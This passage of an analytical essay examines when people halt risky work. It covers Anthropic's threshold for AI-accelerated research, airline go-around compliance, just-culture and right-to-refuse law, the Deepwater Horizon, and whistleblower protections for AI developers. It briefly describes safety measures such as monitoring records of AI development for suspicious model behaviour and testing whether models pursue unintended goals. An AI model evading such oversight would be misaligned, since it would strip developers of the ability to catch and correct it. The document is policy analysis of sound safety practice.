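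Anthropic's threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the quickest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues. Anthropic changed this definition in April and again in July, and acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A circuit breaker's trigger takes a second to check, but checking this one requires estimating how fast AI would have advanced without AI assistance.

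The announcement appeared in an amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's planned sale of shares. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the wording changed. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. In the amendment of 10 November, it based the decision on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on anything it had seen in current models. The day before, it had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this.

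Acting on a forecast is sensible here, because the evidence for acceleration arrives after the research that caused it. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR, a non-profit evaluator that saw the unredacted evidence, said Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing forecasts for future models, among other things. The extent of past acceleration is also disputed. In August Anthropic put it at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

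Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Its policy lists company plans for this level, including keeping records of all critical AI development, using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour, and testing its models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of this work had begun months earlier. The clearest new obligation is an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. That obligation may not apply yet, because Anthropic had not classified any released model as past the threshold. Anthropic would have to delay only in the two situations involving competitors. Zinner notes that the company was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports.

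The previous policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), would have required much more. It had a similar threshold, for a model able to cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Once a model reached it, Anthropic needed, at a minimum, security against theft by states and a written case that it had reduced the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic might have argued in November that no halt was due yet, because it had never fully specified that security standard and the threshold concerned what a model could do, not what the company expected of later models. But it would have had to show that its current models were safely below the threshold, at a time when it called its own assessment uncertain.

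A halt at this point would also have been unusually expensive. The threshold is meant to catch the start of AI self-improvement, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

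## Do people stop when promised no blame? Airline go-arounds

By the usual estimate, about 97% of airline crews on unstable approaches land anyway, even though their company requires a go-around and few pilots expect a reprimand for flying one. Pilots can tell from their instruments within seconds whether an approach is outside its limits, while an AI developer may need months to judge whether it has crossed a threshold, and even then its rules may not require a halt.

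### Stabilisation gates and the no-fault rule

Landings are more likely to go wrong when the aircraft arrives too fast or too high, or when the crew lowers the flaps and wheels late. Airlines therefore set a stabilisation gate, a height by which the approach must be within set limits. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends a gate at 1,000 feet above the airport when pilots are relying on instruments and at 500 feet when they can see their way (Beller, Bjurling and colleagues, 2025, *Human-machine collaboration in destabilized approaches*). The Foundation's limits include flying no more than 20 knots above the reference landing speed and descending no faster than 1,000 feet a minute. If the aircraft is outside any one limit below the gate, the crew must go around.

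Under a no-fault policy, the airline promises not to punish a pilot for going around or treat the pilot as a suspect when asking about it, even if the landing would probably have been fine. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) recommends that every airline put such a policy in writing and make sure that managers and crews understand it.

Analysts who study recorded flights often use looser definitions. *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022), from a programme coordinated by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), lists 12 criteria that specialists tested on about 1.4 million flights. Below 500 feet, flying 25 knots above the aircraft's reference speed for three seconds is enough by itself to make an approach unstable. Between 500 and 1,000 feet, the approach counts as unstable only if the aircraft also meets two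 other criteria, such as descending too fast or extending its flaps late.

Analysts use these criteria to study flights afterwards, and pilots are not bound by them. The criteria and the cockpit rule can give different results for the same flight. A pilot in cloud who is 25 knots too fast at 800 feet must go around under the Foundation's limits, but the European analysts would not call the approach unstable if nothing else is wrong.

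### Twelve go-arounds in 10,000 approaches

According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), 4% of airline approaches are unstable, and crews go around on about 3% of those. Of every 10,000 approaches, then, about 400 are unstable, and crews go around on about 12 of them and land the other 388.

The researchers had published almost the same percentages before 2017, in AeroSafety World's *Failure to Mitigate* (2013). The Flight Safety Foundation has also cited studies by Airbus and the American regulator, which found that 3–4% of approaches were unstable and that crews broke off 2–3% of those. The low ends of both ranges would mean 6 go-arounds in 10,000 approaches instead of 12. AeroSafety World's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, published in July 2025, still quoted the 3%.

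The figures also depend on what airlines count. Many set their monitoring software to report an approach only if it breaks more than one limit, although most policies require a go-around if it breaks even one. Blajev and Curtis heard off the record that compliance had long been between 3% and 5% at airlines that track it, except for a couple that put theirs near 100%. There is good reason to believe that most crews land from approaches that should end in a go-around, but much less reason to prefer 3% over 5% as the compliance rate.

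Most go-arounds seem to have causes other than an unstable approach. In records of almost 500,000 flights, Blajev and Curtis found about 29 go-arounds per 10,000 approaches, more than twice the 12 that come from instability. Air traffic controllers order some of the rest, for instance when another aircraft is still on the runway.

*Exploring unstable approaches in aviation* (Kaya, Stallard and colleagues, 2025) analysed 195 safety reports from a single airline about arrivals on one runway at London Gatwick between 2012 and 2023. In 143 cases the crew followed the go-around procedure, and in 43 of those they went around before it required them to. In the other 52 cases the crew broke the procedure, either by landing or by going around late. All 195 flights ended safely, though two landings were slightly firm.

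This figure is not comparable to the 3% compliance rate, though it looks far better. Pilots wrote these reports themselves, and a crew that goes around is probably more likely to file one than a crew that lands without trouble. Of the 52 crews, 37 broke the rule by continuing when they missed the limits at 1,000 feet, but they corrected the problem by 500 feet.

### What 2,340 pilots remembered

The Foundation commissioned the Presage Group, a company that sells behavioural risk analysis, to find out why pilots don't comply. In all, 2,340 pilots worldwide answered its anonymous online survey. Two-thirds were captains, and the median experience was 10,000 flying hours. Each described their most recent unstable approach at or below the gate, including what they had noticed, felt and said.

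In the previous five years, 27% of the pilots had only gone around from such approaches, 21% had only landed, and 52% had done both. The researchers randomly assigned those who had done both to describe either a go-around or a landing. Pilots who always go around may be more cautious than pilots who never do, but random assignment should remove that difference within this group, leaving only differences between the two kinds of event.

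| Answers from the randomly assigned pilots | Recalled a go-around | Recalled a landing |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Had a gut feeling of threat (1–6) | 4.30 | 3.29 |
| Expected company support for a go-around (1–6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Said their company reprimands go-arounds | 7% | 4% |
| Said their company reprimands continuing an unstable approach | 50% | 45% |
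| Felt pressure from peers or the profession to land (1–4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Thought afterwards that they had decided rightly (1–6) | 5.74 | 3.51 |

These answers show little fear of punishment. Very few pilots in either group thought their company reprimanded pilots for go-arounds, and both groups expected strong support for going around. The small differences on these points were not statistically significant. The groups differed most in how dangerous the approach had seemed to them.

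In the earlier calculation, a no-fault promise reduces the blame for stopping but does not change the pilot's estimate of the chance of disaster. A pilot who is sure the landing is manageable has little reason to go around, even if nobody would blame them for it.

Pilots who landed may have been partly right about the danger. Those who recalled a go-around were more likely to report wind shear (20% against 13%), poor visibility (19% against 10%) and a wet or otherwise contaminated runway (12% against 6%). Hindsight may also have affected the answers, since pilots describing a landing already knew it had ended safely, and random assignment cannot remove that effect. Landings made up 36% of the sample and go-arounds 16%. Assigning pilots with equal odds would not produce that split, so either the researchers used unequal odds or more of the pilots asked about a go-around dropped out.

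Many of the pilots who landed regretted it, however. On average, they leaned towards agreeing that they should not have made the decision they did (4.15 out of 6), while those who had gone around firmly disagreed (1.43). Blajev and Curtis suggest that pilots seldom foresee this regret in time to change their minds.

The survey also found deterrents that a company cannot remove by promising no blame. Pilots who landed felt more pressure from their peers than pilots who went around, and they were more reluctant to take on the work of a go-around. These differences were statistically significant but small.

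### Limits that pilots do not believe in

A second experiment in the same survey asked pilots where they would set the limits themselves. The researchers described an imaginary flight, randomly varying the wind, the length of the runway and how well the aircraft could brake on it. They asked pilots to ignore company rules and say how far the aircraft would have to stray on five measures, at several heights, before they would go around.

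Their limits fell well below the usual 1,000-foot gate. They thought an aircraft should be on the correct path by about 800 feet but could still correct its speed and rate of descent until about 500 feet. Poor braking made them much more cautious. A separate survey at six North American airlines, with 2,035 responses, found a similar pattern when it asked for the lowest height at which a go-around would be safe. For an aircraft whose wheels and flaps were not yet set for landing, 38% of pilots answered 1,000 feet, compared with only 13% for an aircraft flying 20 to 25 knots too fast.

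Disagreement with the rule does not fully explain why pilots break it. In the main survey, pilots with a mixed history agreed with their company's policy about equally whether they were describing a go-around (4.29 out of 6) or a landing (4.24). Doubts about the limits may make all pilots more willing to land, but they don't explain why pilots with this history sometimes land and sometimes go around.

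### Managers who did not know

Pilots also had little reason to think that management cared whether they followed the policy. William Curtis, an airline captain who worked with Presage and co-led the project, told a safety conference in 2014 that pilots who ignore the policy get "no feedback one way or the other", the Flight Safety Foundation reported.

The researchers also surveyed airline managers. The survey page had 880 visits, but only 164 managers completed the survey, and the analysis covered 128 of them. That is a completion rate of 19%, compared with 34% for the pilots' much longer questionnaire. Blajev and Curtis treat the poor response as a first sign that managers were not engaged with the problem. They also suspect that the managers who did answer were more concerned about it than most.

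Even so, only 32% of them claimed to know the industry's compliance rate, and those who offered an estimate put it at 20% on average. Their average estimate for their own airlines was 34%. Nearly all the airlines had programmes for analysing flight data, but fewer than half of the managers at those airlines could give a compliance rate based on that data, and the average rate they gave was 44%. More than a third of managers did not agree that they debriefed every crew that broke the policy.

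Blajev and Curtis conclude that most of these managers were mistaken. They are probably right, but they partly assume this conclusion by judging airlines against the industry's 3% without having seen those airlines' own records. Some airlines may have done better than the industry, while others may have got a misleadingly good figure from software that ignores approaches with a single deviation.

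Without feedback, each safe landing from an unstable approach makes the limits seem less necessary to pilots, who also tend to continue a plan already under way.

### When the other pilot speaks up

An airliner's second pilot could counter that pull. Of the pilots describing a go-around, 56% recalled someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those describing a landing. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a go-around usually begins with somebody calling for one. Pilots who landed also felt less comfortable challenging a colleague or being challenged.

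Discussing a go-around often did not lead to one. Among the randomly assigned pilots who recalled a landing, 46% said the crew had discussed a go-around. Blajev and Curtis want to replace such discussions with fixed calls. On every approach, the pilot who does not make the decision would announce whether the aircraft is stable. If it is not, that pilot would say "unstable" every 100 feet and finally "go around". A junior pilot would then only have to state a fact, which takes less nerve than criticising a captain. Because the call would be made on every flight, the other pilot could also no longer take silence as approval.

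### Experiments with money and a cockpit warning

Causse, Dehais and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of emotion on pilot decision-making*, tested what happens when going around always carries a penalty. Their participants, 12 in one experiment and six in a brain scanner, were not pilots. They chose whether to land by looking at a simplified landing instrument, on which two markers showed how far the aircraft was from the correct path. When the markers' position was ambiguous, a landing had an even chance of success.

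In some rounds the choice also affected a promised payment. A successful landing earned €5 and a failed one lost €2. A go-around lost €2 if it was necessary and €5 if it was not. With money at stake, participants took more risks. The scans showed activity in brain circuits for emotion and reward. Causse and colleagues argue that the unpleasant consequences of a go-around temporarily impair people's judgement.

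The payoffs offer a simpler explanation. In the ambiguous cases, landing earned €1.50 on average and a go-around lost €3.50, so anyone who wanted the money should have landed. The researchers chose these payoffs deliberately, because pilots know that crashes are rare while the trouble of a go-around is certain. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to incentives, but it is weaker evidence on whether emotion clouds their judgement.

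The same payoffs suggest that a no-fault policy might change little. If the experimenters had dropped the extra penalty for an unnecessary go-around, every go-around would have cost €2, and landing would still have had the higher expected payoff. This would have been true even if going around had been free. With go-arounds at €2, going around would have been the better choice only if the penalty for a failed landing had been more than €9. The amounts are arbitrary, but under a real no-fault policy, too, a go-around still uses fuel, causes delay and adds work. Causse and colleagues mention a now-defunct airline that paid passengers a dollar for each minute their flight was late, until one of its crews tried to land through a thunderstorm and crashed.

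Another option is to warn pilots earlier. Beller and colleagues tested a digital assistant in a Munich simulator for SafeTeam, a European research project. About four nautical miles from the runway, the software predicted whether the approach would be unstable. If so, it could show a yellow "STABILIZE" message on the main flight display. Five pilots from three airlines flew 24 approaches, some with the assistant on and some with it off.

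Eight of the approaches were unstable, seven of them because the aircraft was too fast, and only one of the eight ended in a go-around. The software gave only two warnings, one of them for a stable approach. Beller and colleagues see support for the idea that the assistant improves compliance, but one correct warning is not enough evidence for that. Pilots rated their awareness of the situation higher with the assistant on (9.6 against 8.2 out of 11). Since it gave so few warnings, they may simply have felt better for having it.

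The seven unstable landings are hard to attribute to fear of punishment. The pilots had no passengers, schedule or employer to answer to, yet they mostly landed even when their approaches were unstable. The simulator may also have made the danger feel less real, and the trial's limit of 10 knots above the reference speed was strict.

The pilots' comments were more informative than the numbers. They said that a warning four miles out came too late to fix an approach that was too fast, and one wanted it at six miles. One worried that a late message could tempt a pilot to think "I can still make it". A false warning during a busy approach might be worse, because a pilot looking for a nonexistent fault could neglect something else. They also described pressures from outside the cockpit, such as controllers' requests to hold 170 knots until four miles out and pressure to save fuel by delaying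 the flaps.

### When the halt itself is dangerous

The strongest argument against always following the rule is that going around has its own risks. The pilots must add power, climb, retract the flaps and wheels, and rejoin the traffic, all close to the ground. They also get little practice, since a short-haul pilot may go around once or twice a year and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years.

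Blajev and Curtis write that one in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits or running low on fuel. Such reports probably over-represent go-arounds that went badly. In routine flight data, crews of single-aisle jets exceeded the speed limit for extended flaps in 2.4% of go-arounds. This is only one kind of error, so the overall rate of hazardous outcomes could well be higher than 2.4%.

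The project also reviewed 64 go-arounds from accident and incident investigations between 2000 and 2012. The reviewers rated 18 as high risk, 25 as moderate and 21 as posing no particular risk. Pilots' handling was the problem in 34 of the 43 risky cases, most often because they did not start the climb properly. Controllers were responsible in eight, for example by letting another aircraft take off into the path of the one going around. Nine of the go-arounds ended in fatal accidents. The sample was not random, so these proportions do not apply to go-arounds in general.

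Hesitation seems to have caused some of the danger. Crews delayed the decision in 39% of the high-risk cases but only 8% of the moderate ones. High-risk go-arounds were also more likely to surprise the crew and less likely to follow an unstable approach. So a prompt go-around at the gate, which the crew has briefed and half expects, is probably safer than the review as a whole suggests.

Full compliance would lead to about 14 times as many go-arounds. If all 400 unstable approaches in every 10,000 ended in go-arounds, the total would rise from about 29 to about 417. Crews who knew they would have to go around might stabilise earlier, which would reduce that number. But controllers would still have to fit many more climbing aircraft into busy airspace, and some crews would make mistakes while going around that they would not have made by landing.

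The benefit is uncertain too. Blajev and Curtis estimate that a decision to go around could prevent 54% of all accidents. They multiply the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65%) by the share that a go-around would have avoided (83%). But they introduce the 83% as a finding about runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway. Excursions make up about a third of accidents, so on that reading a go-around could prevent about 27% of all accidents. Just over half of landing excursions followed a stable approach and went wrong only during the landing itself, so a check at the gate would have missed them.

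### Fewer halts, better chosen

Blajev and Curtis accept much of this objection. They think crews should go around only when landing is the riskier choice, and they want airlines to drop limits that require go-arounds from very low-risk approaches. Curtis told the 2014 conference, "We don't want to have [flight crews] go around for every single unstable approach." The Foundation drafted narrower criteria but would not adopt them until airlines had tried them.

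In one of their examples, a company could let crews adjust a go-around rule within set limits. The rule would require a go-around if the aircraft had not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. On a short, slippery runway, the crew would keep to seven seconds. On a long, dry one, they could extend the limit to ten if they all agreed before the descent and the runway exceeded the length they needed by a set margin. The crew would still use judgement, but they would do so before they were trying to save a landing.

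The European criteria already partly do this by requiring three deviations above 500 feet. Their designers also found that a limit of 1,000 feet a minute for three seconds flagged too many harmless descents, so they settled on 1,200 feet a minute for five seconds. The 37 Gatwick crews who recovered by 500 feet fit the same pattern, although 37 safe landings are very weak evidence about a risk that may be one in many thousands.

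However, relaxing a rule because people break it would raise compliance even if no crew behaved differently, since many landings that now break the rule would become legal. An airline that relaxes its limits should therefore judge the change by how many crews still land from approaches that remain forbidden, not by the percentage that comply.

### What removing blame can and cannot do

A few airlines may already have solved the problem, but the couple that reported compliance near 100% did so off the record, so outsiders can't check the figure or find out how they achieved it. According to the report on the 2014 conference, some of the project's recommendations came from airlines already working on the issue. Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines set a target for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. They also think automatic warnings could be the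 most effective single measure, though SafeTeam's assistant was not yet good enough to test this.

Counting manual scrams makes stopping look bad. Following up unstable landings would make continuing look bad instead, because crews would have to explain landing but not going around. Pilots would still face no punishment. At present, this would require about 388 conversations with crews for every 10,000 approaches, which is another reason to start with fewer and better limits.

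No-fault policies may still be useful. The Presage survey did not compare airlines with and without them, and pilots who expected a reprimand for going around might do it even less often than they do now. An airline gives up almost nothing by promising not to blame crews, and it would be hard to ask them to stop more often without that promise. But most of the pilots surveyed already believed that their company would support them, so there was little fear left to remove. They landed because the approach looked manageable, the limit looked too strict, and nobody was likely to ask about it afterwards.

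## Does legal protection help employees stop dangerous work?

Most pilots in the Presage survey trusted their company to support a go-around. Employees elsewhere may have less reason to trust theirs, since a company can easily withdraw its promise of support, as General Motors did at Van Nuys. Legal protection should be harder to withdraw, because a court or regulator can enforce it against the employer.

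Suppose a worker on a building site notices a frayed crane cable. She could report it to a safety inspector, refuse to work under the load, or tell the crane driver to stop lifting. Many laws protect people who report a danger. Fewer protect people who refuse a task, and those laws often apply only when the person refusing is in danger. Laws that protect someone who stops other people's work are rare, although many halts require it.

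### Just culture and the line at recklessness

The psychologist James Reason described the idea of a just culture in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. People hide their errors if a company punishes every one, but a company that punishes nothing excuses the few who knowingly endanger others. Reason wanted people to feel safe giving information while knowing which behaviour remained unacceptable. As one test, he recommended asking whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation, in which case blaming the individual achieves little.

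David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, turned this into advice for hospital managers in 2001. He advised them to console someone who made an honest slip, coach someone who took a risk they didn't recognise or believed was justified, and punish only recklessness, meaning consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Under this scheme, most pilots who land from unstable approaches need coaching, because they think the landing is manageable.

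Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, objects that nobody can tell from an act alone whether it was reckless. Someone judges it afterwards, knowing the outcome, and that person is often a manager or prosecutor with their own interests. Dekker therefore thinks who decides what counts as reckless matters more than where the line is set. Likewise, a company that promises to punish only reckless stops can still decide, after seeing what a false alarm cost, that the stop was reckless.

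European aviation law partly addresses Dekker's concern. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers and other aviation staff to report serious safety events, and it bars employers from punishing them on the basis of those reports, except for wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. Each organisation must consult staff representatives before it writes its own just-culture rules, so staff have some say in where the line is drawn before anyone knows whom it will affect. Each country must also name a body to which employees can complain if their employer breaks those rules.

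In US aviation, the agency that receives confidential safety reports is separate from the one that can punish pilots. NASA has run the reporting system since 1976 and removes names before it shares what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives fines and licence suspensions for inadvertent violations if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

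In 2001 Denmark made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and promised not to punish those who filed them. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international group of aviation safety specialists, records that controllers had filed about 15 reports a year before the change and filed 980 in the first year after it. Most of the increase came from kinds of events that controllers had not reported before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, which allow a fairer comparison, roughly tripled, from about 15 to between 40 and 50. Denmark also made reporting compulsory at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the protection. And a controller who reports more readily after an event will not necessarily intervene more readily during one.

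### The right to refuse a dangerous task

In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company put written reprimands in their files. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Labor Department regulation that gave them the right to refuse.

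OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, from the American workplace-safety regulator, sets out when that right applies:

- The worker has asked the employer to remove the danger, where possible, and the employer has not done so.
- The worker genuinely believes that the danger is imminent.
- The threat to life or limb is real enough that a reasonable person would recognise it.
- There is too little time to get an official inspection.

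The right to refuse dangerous work covers honest false alarms. Alaska Safety Alliance's *Refusing to Work because Conditions are Dangerous* (2024) explains that a worker can be acting in good faith even if no imminent danger existed, as long as there were reasonable grounds to believe it did. The right is otherwise narrow. OSHA's archived guidance page *Imminent Danger* warns that workers generally cannot walk off the job over unsafe conditions and tells them to "stay on the job until the problem can be resolved". *Right to Refuse Unsafe Work*, from the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, adds that workers should not expect pay for the time they refuse to work unless their contract provides for it.

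The most important limit for AI developers is that the regulation protects only workers who refuse to put themselves in danger. The text reproduced by OSHA (2019) covers a worker who refuses "to expose himself to the dangerous condition". An engineer who fears that a model could help someone build a biological weapon is in no more danger than anyone else, so the regulation does not protect her.

Other laws are broader. Under the Seaman's Protection Act, sailors may refuse a duty that they reasonably fear would seriously injure "the seaman, other seamen, or the public", according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks*. The Energy Reorganization Act lets nuclear workers report safety concerns, and lets them refuse to take part in a practice that breaks nuclear safety law once they have told their employer why it is illegal. In AI, a right to refuse only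 illegal practices would leave out much of what employees fear, because much of it is legal.

### What happens to people who complain

A right to refuse dangerous work does little to protect an employee who is fired for using it and cannot get her job back. Under the law behind the Whirlpool case, she has 30 days to complain to OSHA, and only the Labor Department can then take her employer to court.

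Complainants seldom win outright. The law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that OSHA decided and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to narrow definitions. It cites two senators who complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to such subsidiaries in 2010.

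These figures probably make the law look weaker than it is, because they leave out settlements. The Government Accountability Office reported that in 2007 about a fifth of people who complained to OSHA under the various whistleblower laws got a favourable result, nearly always by settling. Some of the failed complaints must also have lacked merit.

In the earlier calculation, a one-in-five chance of full compensation for the blame would reduce an employee's average loss from a false-alarm halt from 10 units to 8. Her threshold for stopping would then fall from 20% to about 17%, still far above the 2% that would suit her employer. The law helps much more if it deters her employer from punishing her at all, but employers that never retaliate don't appear in complaint statistics.

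### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean, was preparing to leave the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The well was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget, according to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. BP and Transocean both had policies that let anyone on board stop unsafe work.

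The crew had pumped cement into the bottom of the well to seal it and now had to check that the seal held. They replaced some of the heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater, which reduced the pressure holding back the oil and gas. They then released the remaining pressure in the drill pipe. If the seal was sound, the pressure in the pipe should have fallen to zero and stayed there.

The crew released the pressure repeatedly, and each time it rose again, eventually to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. One Transocean supervisor, Wyman Wheeler, was convinced that something was wrong, but his shift ended. According to BP's supervisors on the rig, his replacement, Jason Anderson, attributed the reading to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud pressed on a rubber seal and passed the pressure on. Anderson died that night and could not give his own account. The commission rejected the bladder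 effect explanation.

The crew then repeated the test on the kill line, a narrower pipe leading into the same well. Nothing flowed from it for 30 minutes, although the drill pipe still showed 1,400 pounds of pressure. Two pipes open to the same well should have shown the same pressure, so the mismatch was a warning. The supervisors accepted the result from the kill line at about 8 p.m. Less than two hours later the well blew out, and the explosions killed 11 people.

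The offshore regulator, which investigated jointly with the Coast Guard, listed the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings as a contributing cause. The commission put more weight on the test itself. Government rules did not require such a test, no industry standard explained how to interpret one, and neither BP nor Transocean had formally trained the crew to do so. The two findings are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. A right to stop is of little use when workers believe there is no danger, and this crew had responded to the abnormal reading by testing again, arguing about it and talking themselves into a harmless explanation.

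Fear may still have played some part. About a month earlier, 46% of the rig's crew members who took part in a survey commissioned by Transocean felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey asked about reporting in general, so it cannot show whether anyone kept quiet about the pressure test.

### Stop-work authority becomes compulsory offshore

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013) made stop-work authority a legal requirement for offshore operators. The regulation, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, requires companies to let anyone halt a job or refuse a task "without fear of reprisal" when there is imminent danger to anyone's life or health, or to the environment. This right is much broader than the one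 in the Whirlpool case, and companies must also make using it part of everyone's responsibility.

FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?* gives the rest of the regulation. Work resumes when the one person with "ultimate work authority" on the rig or platform decides that the danger does not exist or has passed. That decision must be documented as soon as practicable. Companies must also train new staff in the procedure and review it at safety meetings.

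The regulation specifies what companies must put in their safety programmes but contains no procedure for workers dismissed for stopping a job to claim compensation. It also makes compulsory what BP and Transocean had already promised, so it would probably not have saved the Deepwater Horizon by itself. Another change after the accident dealt more directly with what went wrong. Operators must now submit the criteria for a successful pressure test in advance, immediately investigate any sign of failure, and contact the regulator if the test did fail.

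Workers who have the authority to stop work often don't use it. In a cross-industry survey by the RAD Group, a safety consultancy, employees said they stepped in on only about 39% of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw. A common reason for staying quiet was that they expected the other person to become defensive or angry. The company sells training in how to intervene, and people may not remember accurately how often they spoke up, so the figure is only a rough guide. The reason is plausible, though, because pilots who landed from unstable approaches also reported more pressure from their peers. Legal protection from a manager's retaliation cannot prevent colleagues from reacting badly to an interruption.

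In August 2012, staff at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leaking pipe and spent more than two hours trying to deal with it while the plant kept running. The pipe then ruptured, and a cloud of vapour engulfed 19 workers, who all escaped before or as it caught fire. Chevron had a stop-work policy there too. As on the Deepwater Horizon, several people could see the danger and were busy trying to solve the problem. People in that position may feel that they are already acting safely, and each may assume that someone more senior would call a halt if necessary.

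### What protects employees at AI developers

AI companies have given their employees reason to worry about speaking up. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

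Three existing laws and one American bill bear most directly on such cases.

| Law | Reporting a danger | Refusing a task | Halting other people's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Protected for staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Not covered | Not covered |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Protected if the employee reasonably suspects a breach of the law | Protected if the task would break the law | Not covered |
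| EU whistleblower directive | Protected for breaches of the AI Act | Not covered | Not covered |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Protected, including dangers that break no law | Not covered | Not covered |

None of them mentions a person who halts a training run.

### California's SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the main American law written for AI whistleblowers. The law protects staff who disclose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They can report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee monthly on their response to the report.

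The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who operates the computers for a training run may well not be covered, although she might be the first to notice a problem and the person best able to stop the run. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

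A safety researcher in the covered group is protected when she tells her manager that a run is catastrophically dangerous. Suppose the manager disagrees, she shuts the run down herself, and the company fires her. If she can show that her warning contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her even without the warning. That standard is demanding, but the company might well meet it by pointing to her unauthorised shutdown of an expensive training run.

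Two laws together could give some employees a right to refuse. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a workplace notice on California's general whistleblower law, explains that employers may not retaliate against someone who refuses to take part in an activity that would break a state or federal law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a framework required a halt and managers ordered staff to continue, an engineer could argue that continuing was illegal and that she had a right to refuse.

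The argument has limits. Advocate Magazine's *Protecting whistleblowers* notes that California law treats refusing separately from reporting, and a state appeal court held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that someone who refuses must show that the activity would have broken the law. An honest mistake is therefore riskier for an employee who refuses than for one who reports. The argument also works only if the published framework contains a duty to halt, so a developer that rewrites its framework to leave more to judgement reduces what its staff can lawfully refuse to do. Even a successful refusal would only excuse the engineer from the work, and the company could ask a colleague to continue it.

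### The American bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill in Congress on 15 May 2025, with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role. It would offer reinstatement and double back pay to those who suffer retaliation, and employers could not use contracts to make staff give up these rights.

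The bill would also protect reports of a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial danger, even if the company has broken no law. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers this the bill's most important improvement on existing law. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want to delete the words about an appropriate response. Under the current wording, an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence.

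They also want the bill to protect people who refuse an order, which it does not do now. But their amendment would apply only when the employee reasonably believes that obeying would break federal law or a state law on AI. Unlike the California court's reading, it would protect an employee who makes an honest mistake about the law, but it would not protect an engineer who refuses to continue a lawful training run because they think it is too dangerous. Their other proposals include protection for outside evaluators, who often test models before release but do not work for the developer.

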